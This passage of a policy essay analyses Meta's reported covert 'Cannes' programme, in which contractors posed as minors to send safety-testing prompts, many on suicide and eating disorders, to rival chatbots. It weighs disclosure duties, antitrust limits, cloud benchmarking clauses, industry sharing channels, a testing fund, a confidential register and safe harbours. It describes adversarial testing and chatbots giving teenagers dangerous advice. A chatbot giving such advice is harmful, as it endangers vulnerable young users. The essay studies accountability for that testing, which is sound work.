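They also define the conflict precisely. Let P be the information that one party wants to keep private and R the information that the other party requires from it. A privacy problem exists whenever P and R overlap. They wrote this definition for evaluators who have the developer's agreement, but it also helps separate the stages of a covert test.

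Before a covert test, the testing company needs to keep the accounts, dates and questions secret. The target company needs almost no information at this stage, because there are no findings yet. The tester can publicly announce its testing programme without revealing any of the secret details. Artificial Analysis tells every laboratory it works with that it uses secret accounts, and it still gets usable results.

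If a test produces a seriously dangerous reply, the tester can report that reply without explaining the rest of the project, although the report might identify one account used in the test.

After the test, the tester no longer needs to keep the dates or accounts secret. It can disclose the failures, how often they occurred, the dates and, if relevant, the accounts. It still needs to protect the questions it wants to use again, but it can share a few as examples.

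The questions are less secret than they seem, because the tester has already sent them to the rival's servers. Bucknall and colleagues report that the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions because OpenAI's systems could have recorded the fully private set. So Meta can't claim that a report after the August round would have exposed questions it had carefully protected until then.

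### Studying competitors is normal

Meta defended Cannes as industry-standard practice, and The Next Web agrees that testing a rival's product "is not unusual on its own". Mystery-shopping guidelines also let a client study a competitor in secret and keep the results. On this argument, AI companies should be free to test rivals without reporting it because companies in every industry do.

This is a good argument for silence about ordinary comparisons. Meta doesn't have to tell OpenAI that it finds ChatGPT's poetry weak. But the custom developed around findings that endanger nobody, such as slow service at a competitor's petrol station. Working for a rival station would not be a good reason to keep quiet about fuel leaking from a pump. The custom is therefore weak evidence of what companies should do in the rare case that they find a danger.

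Meta also objected when others tested its chatbots in a similar way. The word "manipulative" probably referred to how the Journal's testers steered the conversations. Meta can consistently believe that such tests are useful but unrepresentative. If so, the same caution applies to Cannes, whose prompts also aimed to get chatbots to break their rules. If Meta thought that method unfair to its own chatbots, it had more reason to let its rivals see and dispute the results.

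### Whether a duty to disclose would mean fewer tests

A company might stop testing if it had to hand over the results. Nobody seems to have made this argument publicly in the dispute over Cannes, but economists have worked out a version of it for companies that test their own products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that can pay to learn how much harm a product does. If disclosure is voluntary, a company announces good results and hides bad ones. Customers become suspicious when a company says nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never ran the test, so its silence doesn't ruin the company.

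An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose customers value a product at anything from $0 to $100, evenly spread, and it costs nothing to make. The product is equally likely to be safe or to do $40 of harm to each buyer. If customers expect harm h, the company's best price is (100 − h)/2 and its profit per potential customer is (100 − h)²/400. The profit is $25 if the product is known to be safe, $9 if it is known to be harmful and $16 if nobody knows which it is.

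If disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests earns either $25 or $9 per potential customer, an average of $17. A company that doesn't test earns $16, so testing adds only $1.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half the companies test. A silent company is then either untested or hiding bad news, so customers expect about $27 of harm from its product, which leaves it a profit of about $13.40. A company that tests earns $25 if its product is safe and about $13.40 by staying silent if it isn't, an average of about $19.20. The test is therefore worth nearly $6 to a company, almost six times what it would be worth if the company had to disclose bad news.

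Polinsky and Shavell find that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Compulsory disclosure gives customers more of what companies know, but voluntary disclosure gives companies a reason to learn more. Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if a government could perfectly regulate testing. The EU's AI Act takes a step in that direction by requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them.

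A company that tests a rival, by contrast, benefits from bad news about the rival, and reporting problems privately makes the rival stronger. A duty to report would therefore put the tester at a disadvantage, since Meta would pay hundreds of contractors and OpenAI would get a free safety check. But Meta said that it wanted to make chatbot responses safe and age-appropriate. It could have told OpenAI what went wrong with ChatGPT and still learned everything it needed for its own chatbot. A company that would cancel the project rather than share those findings presumably wanted an advantage over its rival as well.

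Losing some secret tests of rivals' models would also do less damage than losing tests of a company's own products, because results that the tester keeps to itself can at most protect its own users.

Two other problems with a duty to disclose are harder to answer. Polinsky and Shavell assume the state has some chance of discovering whether a company holds the information, since otherwise it could not enforce disclosure. If a company tests a rival covertly, that chance may be close to zero. And a duty that applied only to serious findings might tempt a company to collect replies without scoring them, so that officially it had found nothing. It would be better to base the duty on what the replies contained than on whether anyone had marked them as failures.

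### Competition law and selective reports

Lawyers for American developers worry about contact between competitors. Just Security's August 2026 article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that antitrust law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly. The director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made lawyers more nervous. The article's writers had drafted their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill, so they had a reason to emphasise the fear.

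That bill, which members of both parties introduced on 23 July 2026, would protect companies that share information about six kinds of AI security risk, including weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. None of the six obviously covers a chatbot's advice to a 13-year-old, so the bill would give little protection to a report about Cannes. A company would also have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address the listed risks, which would be difficult if it had used the same spreadsheet to improve its product.

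Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to "moat digging" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company did not need a waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google.

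The most serious legal risk concerns agreements between rivals. Holland & Knight's legal guide, *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that regulators could treat a joint promise to slow development as competitors agreeing to restrict output or innovation. A report that a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice needs no promise in return, restricts nobody's output, and describes something that has already happened in a product anyone can use. The risk would grow if the companies went on to discuss prices or release dates, or agreed to withdraw a feature together. This reasoning is an inference, and a cautious lawyer might still object. But Anthropic and OpenAI sent each other much more detailed findings in 2025 and published them, apparently without any action from a competition authority.

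A tester could also publish the conversations in which ChatGPT failed and leave out those in which its own chatbot did worse. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that voluntary disclosure would lead to this kind of selection, because a company free to choose publishes what helps it. Complete reporting is a better remedy than silence. If the tester privately sent the rival all the replies, including the safe ones, before publishing, the rival could point out a misleading selection.

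### The same question for four tests

These arguments give different answers for different tests of a rival, and the table applies them to four. Its answers are judgements, because no existing rule determines them.

| Test | Before | During | After | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee asks a rival's chatbot ten questions | Nothing | Report any reply that could seriously hurt someone | Nothing more | Subject matter |
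| A company publishes a benchmark that it ran through a rival's API under its own name | Nothing | Report an urgent flaw | Publish the method, the scores and the competing interest, and state any other use of the answers | Competitive use |
| A company sends 45,000 prompts from fake minors | Give public notice of the programme | Report urgent flaws and any alert set off by an invented child | Send each rival its findings and a list of the accounts; let an outsider check how the company used the answers | Subject matter, then deception and competitive use |
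| A charity does the same | Give public notice of the programme | The same as for the company | Send each company its findings and the accounts, and publish the method and results | Subject matter and deception |

Asking a rival's model ten questions establishes very little about its safety. If all ten replies are safe, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate ten safe replies would happen about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Requiring an employee to file a report every time she tries a competitor's product would be unreasonable. But if she poses as a 13-year-old and one of the ten replies explains how to hide bulimia, she has found a danger worth reporting, even with so small a test, and telling the company takes only an email.

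A published benchmark is the easiest case. The company uses an account in its own name, and the rival can find almost everything it needs to dispute the scores in what the company publishes. Anthropic's tests of political even-handedness worked much like this. But the rival can't tell from the publication whether the company kept the answers and later trained a model on them. Doing so would turn an acceptable benchmark into distillation, even though the prompts were the same.

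If the fake minors' prompts had been about geography, there would have been no safety findings to share with the rivals, and the dispute would have been about contracts and how the answers were used. If Meta had sent the same questions about suicide under its own name, it would still have had a reason to report the dangerous replies, but no fake children to explain. A project with only three fake teenagers and 60 prompts would have needed less record-keeping but the same report. The subject matter therefore decides whether the target company should hear about the findings. Deception adds a duty to identify the accounts afterwards, competitive use adds a duty to explain how the answers were used, and scale mostly affects how much formality is reasonable.

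A charity that secretly tests a company's model lacks a competitor's motive, but the test still involves deception and may still burden reviewers. Charities also benefit from alarming results, which bring attention and donations. They usually disclose their tests, because the purpose of the work is to publish. Common Sense Media has published ratings of chatbots from both Meta and OpenAI, and reported that Meta AI planned dangerous activities with teenagers and dismissed real requests for support. It also took its concerns to the US Senate in September 2025, where Torney (2025) testified that chatbots keep teenagers talking by constantly validating their feelings and asking follow-up questions.

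In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy went further than Cannes in one respect, by testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with multi-step adversarial scenarios. It compared the replies with the kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill on social media safety and published the results. Meta could therefore read an outsider's findings about its own chatbot, whereas its rivals could not read the findings from Cannes.

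## Ways to organise accountability for secret tests

Meta could have reported its Cannes findings by email, but it didn't have to. A company that would rather not report a secret test will do so only if someone else can discover the test or if reporting brings it some benefit. Cloud companies already put rules on benchmarking into their contracts. AI developers have a channel for telling each other about flaws, and some have promised not to punish outsiders who test their models and report the results. Other options are a common fund for independent testers and a confidential register of secret tests. Parts of both exist elsewhere, but nobody seems to run either for tests of rival chatbots.

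### Cloud contracts that let the target test back

In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published tests in which Oracle's database performed badly. Oracle then banned customers from publishing benchmarks, and other software companies copied the ban, known as a DeWitt clause.

The three largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power and AI models, now allow benchmarks if the customer accepts being tested in return. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, imposes the strictest duty on customers to share information. Any customer that runs a benchmark, or has someone else run it, must give AWS "all information necessary to replicate such Benchmark", even if the customer publishes nothing. The customer also agrees that AWS "may perform and disclose the results of Benchmarks of your products or services", even if the customer's own terms forbid this.

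Google Cloud requires customers to disclose "all necessary information to replicate the Tests" only when they publish the results. Customers must run the tests themselves, and nobody may test on behalf of a very large cloud provider without Google's written consent. Microsoft's benchmarking clause applies to customers that sell a competing product. By using the service, such a customer "waives any restrictions on competitive use and benchmark testing" in its own terms. If the customer publishes a benchmark, Microsoft can ask for the information needed to repeat it and for access to the competing product.

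None of these clauses covered Cannes, because the contractors used consumer apps and not rented cloud services. The table imagines that each one had.

| Clause | When the tester owes information | Result for Cannes |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | When it runs the test | Meta would have owed the prompts and method, even without publishing |
| Google Cloud | When it publishes | Covalen's involvement would have broken the rule, but Meta would have owed no information |
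| Microsoft | When it publishes and Microsoft asks | Meta would have owed nothing |

Even the AWS clause would not have given the target companies Meta's scores. It requires the tester to hand over what is needed to repeat the test, so OpenAI would have had to rerun the prompts and score the replies itself. OpenAI could also have tried the same prompts on Meta's chatbot, and that possibility might have led Meta to write them more carefully.

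The company whose terms contain the clause has to enforce it, by closing accounts or suing, and it can do neither unless it knows about the test. AWS also requires customers to give accurate details when they register. A tester willing to pose as a made-up teenager would probably ignore both rules. These clauses therefore work best on customers that use their real names and have a business relationship to lose.

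### A channel between developers

The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all member firms signed, after the Forum worked with their experts and lawyers to define what they could share. Meta had joined the Forum in 2024, so it signed with Google and OpenAI months before the largest known round of Cannes ended.

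The agreement might have covered the Cannes findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* counts jailbreaks and other attempts to bypass a model's safeguards among the flaws to share, and many Cannes prompts were such attempts. But sharing is voluntary, and the Forum is mainly concerned with larger dangers. Its *Progress Update* describes the channel's purpose as exchanging information on risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

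Meta does not appear to have used the Frontier Model Forum's channel for Cannes, since neither Google nor OpenAI knew about the testing. Character.AI would have heard through the Forum only if another member had passed on the warning. In August 2026 the Forum's website listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as member companies, but not Meta. It is unclear whether Meta has left.

Competition law limits what members can tell each other, but it need not stop them from warning each other. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because it is very different from sharing prices or business plans. A report that a chatbot tells children how to hide bulimia is closer to that kind of technical information. A spreadsheet comparing every company's failure rate would be riskier. If each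 developer could see that its rivals did as badly, none would have much reason to improve, and customers would lose the benefit of competition over safety. Meta should therefore have sent each company only the findings about its own chatbot.

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, and suggested that developers could also brief government agencies on early red-teaming results. These briefings would be informal, and nobody could punish a member for staying silent. In a presentation published by the US standards agency NIST, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company typically informs an authority within a set time after an incident. The Forum's channel has no comparable deadline. Members' main sanction against a company that takes information and gives none is to share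 less with it. That may matter to a developer that relies on warnings about cyberattacks, but it gives members little influence over one that has lost interest in the Forum.

### Independent testers paid from a common fund

Developers could also pay into a fund that hires independent testers to examine all their chatbots in secret. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research, but it gives grants to researchers and does not run regular secret tests of its donors' products. A fund for testers could copy the ban on competitors from America's federally funded housing tests and the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that payment must not depend on the findings.

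Developers that contribute to the fund would agree in advance to let its testers open dummy accounts, so the testers would not be breaking the developers' terms of service. The developers would know that tests take place but not the dates, accounts or questions. If a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice, the fund would tell the chatbot's owner at once. It would publish a comparison of all the chatbots at a fixed time after each round. Each developer would sign a contract to pay for several years, so it could not withdraw its money after a bad result. The fund's board could sue a contributor that stopped paying, but it would have no power over a developer that never joined.

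Under this arrangement, the fund could have asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Meta's own chatbot the same questions. Meta would have received a comparison without hiring hundreds of people to pose as teenagers. The fund would have kept the rivals' replies, which would have ended most of the argument about whether Meta was using them to improve its products.

The cost would be small for companies of this size. Suppose a round produced 45,000 replies, matching the number of prompts in the known Cannes round, and a trained reader spent two minutes on each. The reading would take 1,500 hours and, at an illustrative rate of $50 an hour, cost $75,000. Four rounds a year would cost $300,000, or $60,000 for each of five developers. Designing the questions, supporting the readers and managing the fund could easily multiply this several times, but it would still be far less than one of these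 companies spends on a model.

Developers might try to steer the fund towards risks that their own products handle well. The fund could limit this by choosing its own questions and charging everyone the same amount. A developer could also pay its share and carry on with its own secret tests. A general ban on tests by competitors would be the wrong remedy, because it would also have prevented Anthropic's published comparisons and its exchange with OpenAI. The ban on competitors should instead apply to the people who work for the fund.

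### A confidential register

A confidential register would let a company keep a test secret from its rival while creating a record that someone else could open later. No regulator or AI institute appears to run one for tests of rivals' models, and no detailed proposal seems to have appeared. Something similar exists in science. On the Open Science Framework, a website for researchers, a team can file its plan for a study before it starts and keep the plan private for up to four years. A register of secret AI tests could work like this:

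1. Before a round, the tester files its purpose, the target companies, any contractors, the planned uses of the replies and the name of a responsible manager. It also files the addresses of its dummy accounts.
2. If a target company notices suspicious accounts, it sends their addresses to the registrar, who checks them against the register. If they match, the registrar opens the entry to the target company.
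3. Six months after a round ends, the registrar sends each target company its own results and publishes a version without the questions.

The fixed period would have opened the Cannes entry, but a complaint would not have, because none of the target companies had noticed the testing. If the big round ended on 31 August 2025, Google, OpenAI and Character.AI would have received their results by the end of February 2026, four months before WIRED's report. Urgent flaws would still need the much shorter deadlines that security researchers use.

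The tester could keep its questions secret even from the registrar by filing only a digital fingerprint of them. If m is the file of questions and r is a long random number, the fingerprint is c = H(r, m), where H is a standard function such as SHA-256. The random number stops the registrar from guessing a likely file and checking whether it produces c. When the entry opens, the tester hands over r and m, and anyone can check that they produce c. To swap in different questions, the tester would need two files with the same fingerprint, and finding them would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with SHA-256, far more than any computer could make.

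A fingerprint proves that a document has not changed, but not that the tester followed it. A company could also file ten plans with different purposes and later open only the most innocent one. The registrar would therefore have to number every filing and open all of them.

Britain's AI Security Institute or America's CAISI would know how to read the entries, but neither can force a developer to file one. The EU's AI Office has powers over developers' own models, so a compulsory register would probably need a new law, which would also have to exempt the entries from freedom of information requests. Companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to use a voluntary register.

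### The entry for Cannes

According to Republic World's *Meta's Dark AI Experiment*, one spreadsheet listed dozens of invented people whose email accounts all had the same password. The entry below uses public information and leaves the rest blank.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester and contractor | Meta; Covalen |
| Target products | ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI |
| Responsible manager | BLANK |
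| Dates | One round ended in August 2025; work continued until at least 21 April 2026; start date BLANK |
| Size | More than 45,000 prompts in one round; hundreds of contractors; total BLANK |
| Accounts | Invented under-18s with throwaway Gmail and Outlook addresses; total BLANK |
| Purpose | "Comprehensive AI safety benchmarking", according to Covalen; any plan written before the tests BLANK |
| Questions | 3,748 in one spreadsheet, many on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; the rest BLANK |
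| Versions of the models tested | BLANK |
| Scoring method | BLANK |
| Results | A few reported refusals; scores BLANK |
| Use of the replies | Not for training, according to Meta; other uses BLANK |
| People who received the replies | BLANK |
| Dangerous replies reported to the target companies | None known |
| Instructions for handling illegal replies | BLANK |
| Support for the contractors | BLANK |

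Meta could probably fill in most of these blanks from documents it already has. The leak revealed the accounts' details and some of the questions, both of which a register would have kept confidential, but not the scores, which the register would have shared.

### Protection for testers who report

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies offer two safe harbours to people who test their models in the public interest and follow rules on reporting flaws. The legal one would protect them from lawsuits, and the technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. To stop criminals posing as researchers, companies could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies. People who lost their accounts could appeal. The paper argues that companies' own researcher programmes are no substitute, because they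 admit few people and depend on the companies' goodwill.

Companies have since accepted part of this. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against evaluators they have admitted. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. Neither arrangement gives general protection to a tester who opens a dummy account without asking.

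A company could extend its safe harbour to rivals. OpenAI, for example, might promise not to sue a competitor that reported dangerous replies within seven days, identified its accounts after each round and did not train models on the answers. Meta would not have qualified, because it did none of this reporting. It also had little reason to want the protection, since no target company is known to have sued it. The promise would help a charity or university researcher who can't afford a lawsuit far more, so it would probably lead to more testing by outsiders but not change what the largest companies do.

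The company that makes the promise would normally decide whether a tester had kept to the rules, and it might be strict with a tester whose findings embarrassed it. Testers could also abuse the arrangement. For example, a company that wanted to distil Claude could call its project safety research, send a few flaw reports and keep millions of replies. A register would help because an outside registrar could compare the tester's filed plan with its records. Companies could then protect only registered tests, which would give testers a reason to file.

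### The people who do the testing

None of the four existing or proposed arrangements outside the register covers the contractors in much detail, although they read the worst of the material. According to Mint, one Cannes prompt asked whether it was normal to fantasise about eating a neighbour's child. Workers received instructions to create the accounts, but it is not publicly known whether Meta or Covalen wrote the instructions or who approved the prompts.

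If the contractors worked in Ireland, where Covalen has a large operation, their employer had the main legal duty to protect their health. The Safety, Health and Welfare at Work Act 2005 requires employers to do this as far as is reasonably practicable. A client that designs the work has a less obvious responsibility, but former moderators have tried to hold clients to account as well as employers. In 2019 Chris Gray, who had moderated Facebook posts in Dublin, sued both Facebook's Irish company and CPL, the recruitment group that employed him and includes Covalen.

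Contractors also need written instructions to stop if a chatbot returns illegal material, with details of whom to tell and whether they may keep a copy. The Covalen workers' fear of breaking the law was reasonable, because possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the reason. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such material, since developers could not safely do so under existing law. A contract between Meta and Covalen could not have given the workers that legal permission.

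Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 gives some protection to contractors and agency workers as well as employees. It covers those who reasonably believe that they are reporting a crime, a danger to someone's health or a failure to meet a legal obligation, even if they turn out to be wrong. A contract can't take this protection away. If an employer punishes a worker who has made such a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for some other reason, which would matter at a firm that is cutting jobs.

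A worker can report to the employer or a designated authority fairly easily, but the Act sets stricter conditions for going to a journalist. Normally the worker must have reported the problem without proper action being taken, or must reasonably believe the danger is urgent or the authorities would not deal with it. It is not known whether the former Cannes contractors reported their concerns before speaking to WIRED. A fear of creating child abuse material would probably count as a concern about a crime. A breach of ChatGPT's terms of service is a weaker basis, since a court would have to treat Meta's contract with OpenAI as a legal obligation under the Act.

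American contractors would have less protection. California's SB 53 would not have covered them, and no general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not if they reveal it to a reporter.

### Cost, enforcement and gaming

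| Design | Does it exist? | Who learns what, and when | Who enforces it | Cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal cloud clause | Yes, at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft | The cloud company learns the method when the customer tests or publishes | The cloud company | Very low | Use a false account, or avoid publishing |
| Developers' channel | Yes, at the Frontier Model Forum | Members learn what another member chooses to share, at any time | Nobody, beyond pressure from members | Low | Share trivial findings |
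| Common fund | Only in part | Developers learn of urgent flaws at once; the public gets the scores after each round | The fund, by contract | Highest | Steer the fund towards easy questions |
| Confidential register | No | The registrar learns of a test beforehand; target companies learn on complaint or after six months | The registrar, if a law gives it powers | Moderate | Never file |
| Safe harbour | In part, under the EU Code and some companies' policies | The target company gets the report before the public does | The company that made the promise, or a court | Low | Disguise distillation as research |

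The cloud clause would take little effort to adopt and is already used in contracts. AI developers could copy AWS's version into the terms of their consumer apps now, but it would mostly catch testers who were honest about who they were. The fund would produce the most trustworthy results but would not affect tests that companies run for themselves. Only a compulsory register would apply to a company that wants to keep its test secret, and it would work only if the registrar could find out about unregistered tests.

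Contractors who work on a secret test are the people most likely to reveal it. Suppose a law fined a company $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, for each unregistered test. If the chance of discovery were 5 per cent, the expected fine would be only $50,000, which a large company might ignore. But suppose the registrar also accepted confidential reports from workers, and each of 300 contractors had a 0.5 per cent chance of making one. If they acted independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent, and the expected fine would be about $780,000.

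These figures are invented, and workers who talk to each other don't act independently. But the calculation shows why a project with hundreds of contractors is hard to hide for long, and WIRED did speak to five people who knew about Cannes. Under the same assumptions, a team of five would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of being discovered. A team that small could still send 45,000 prompts with a script, so a register that relied on whistleblowers would miss some large tests unless it could also check the accounts that target companies found suspicious.
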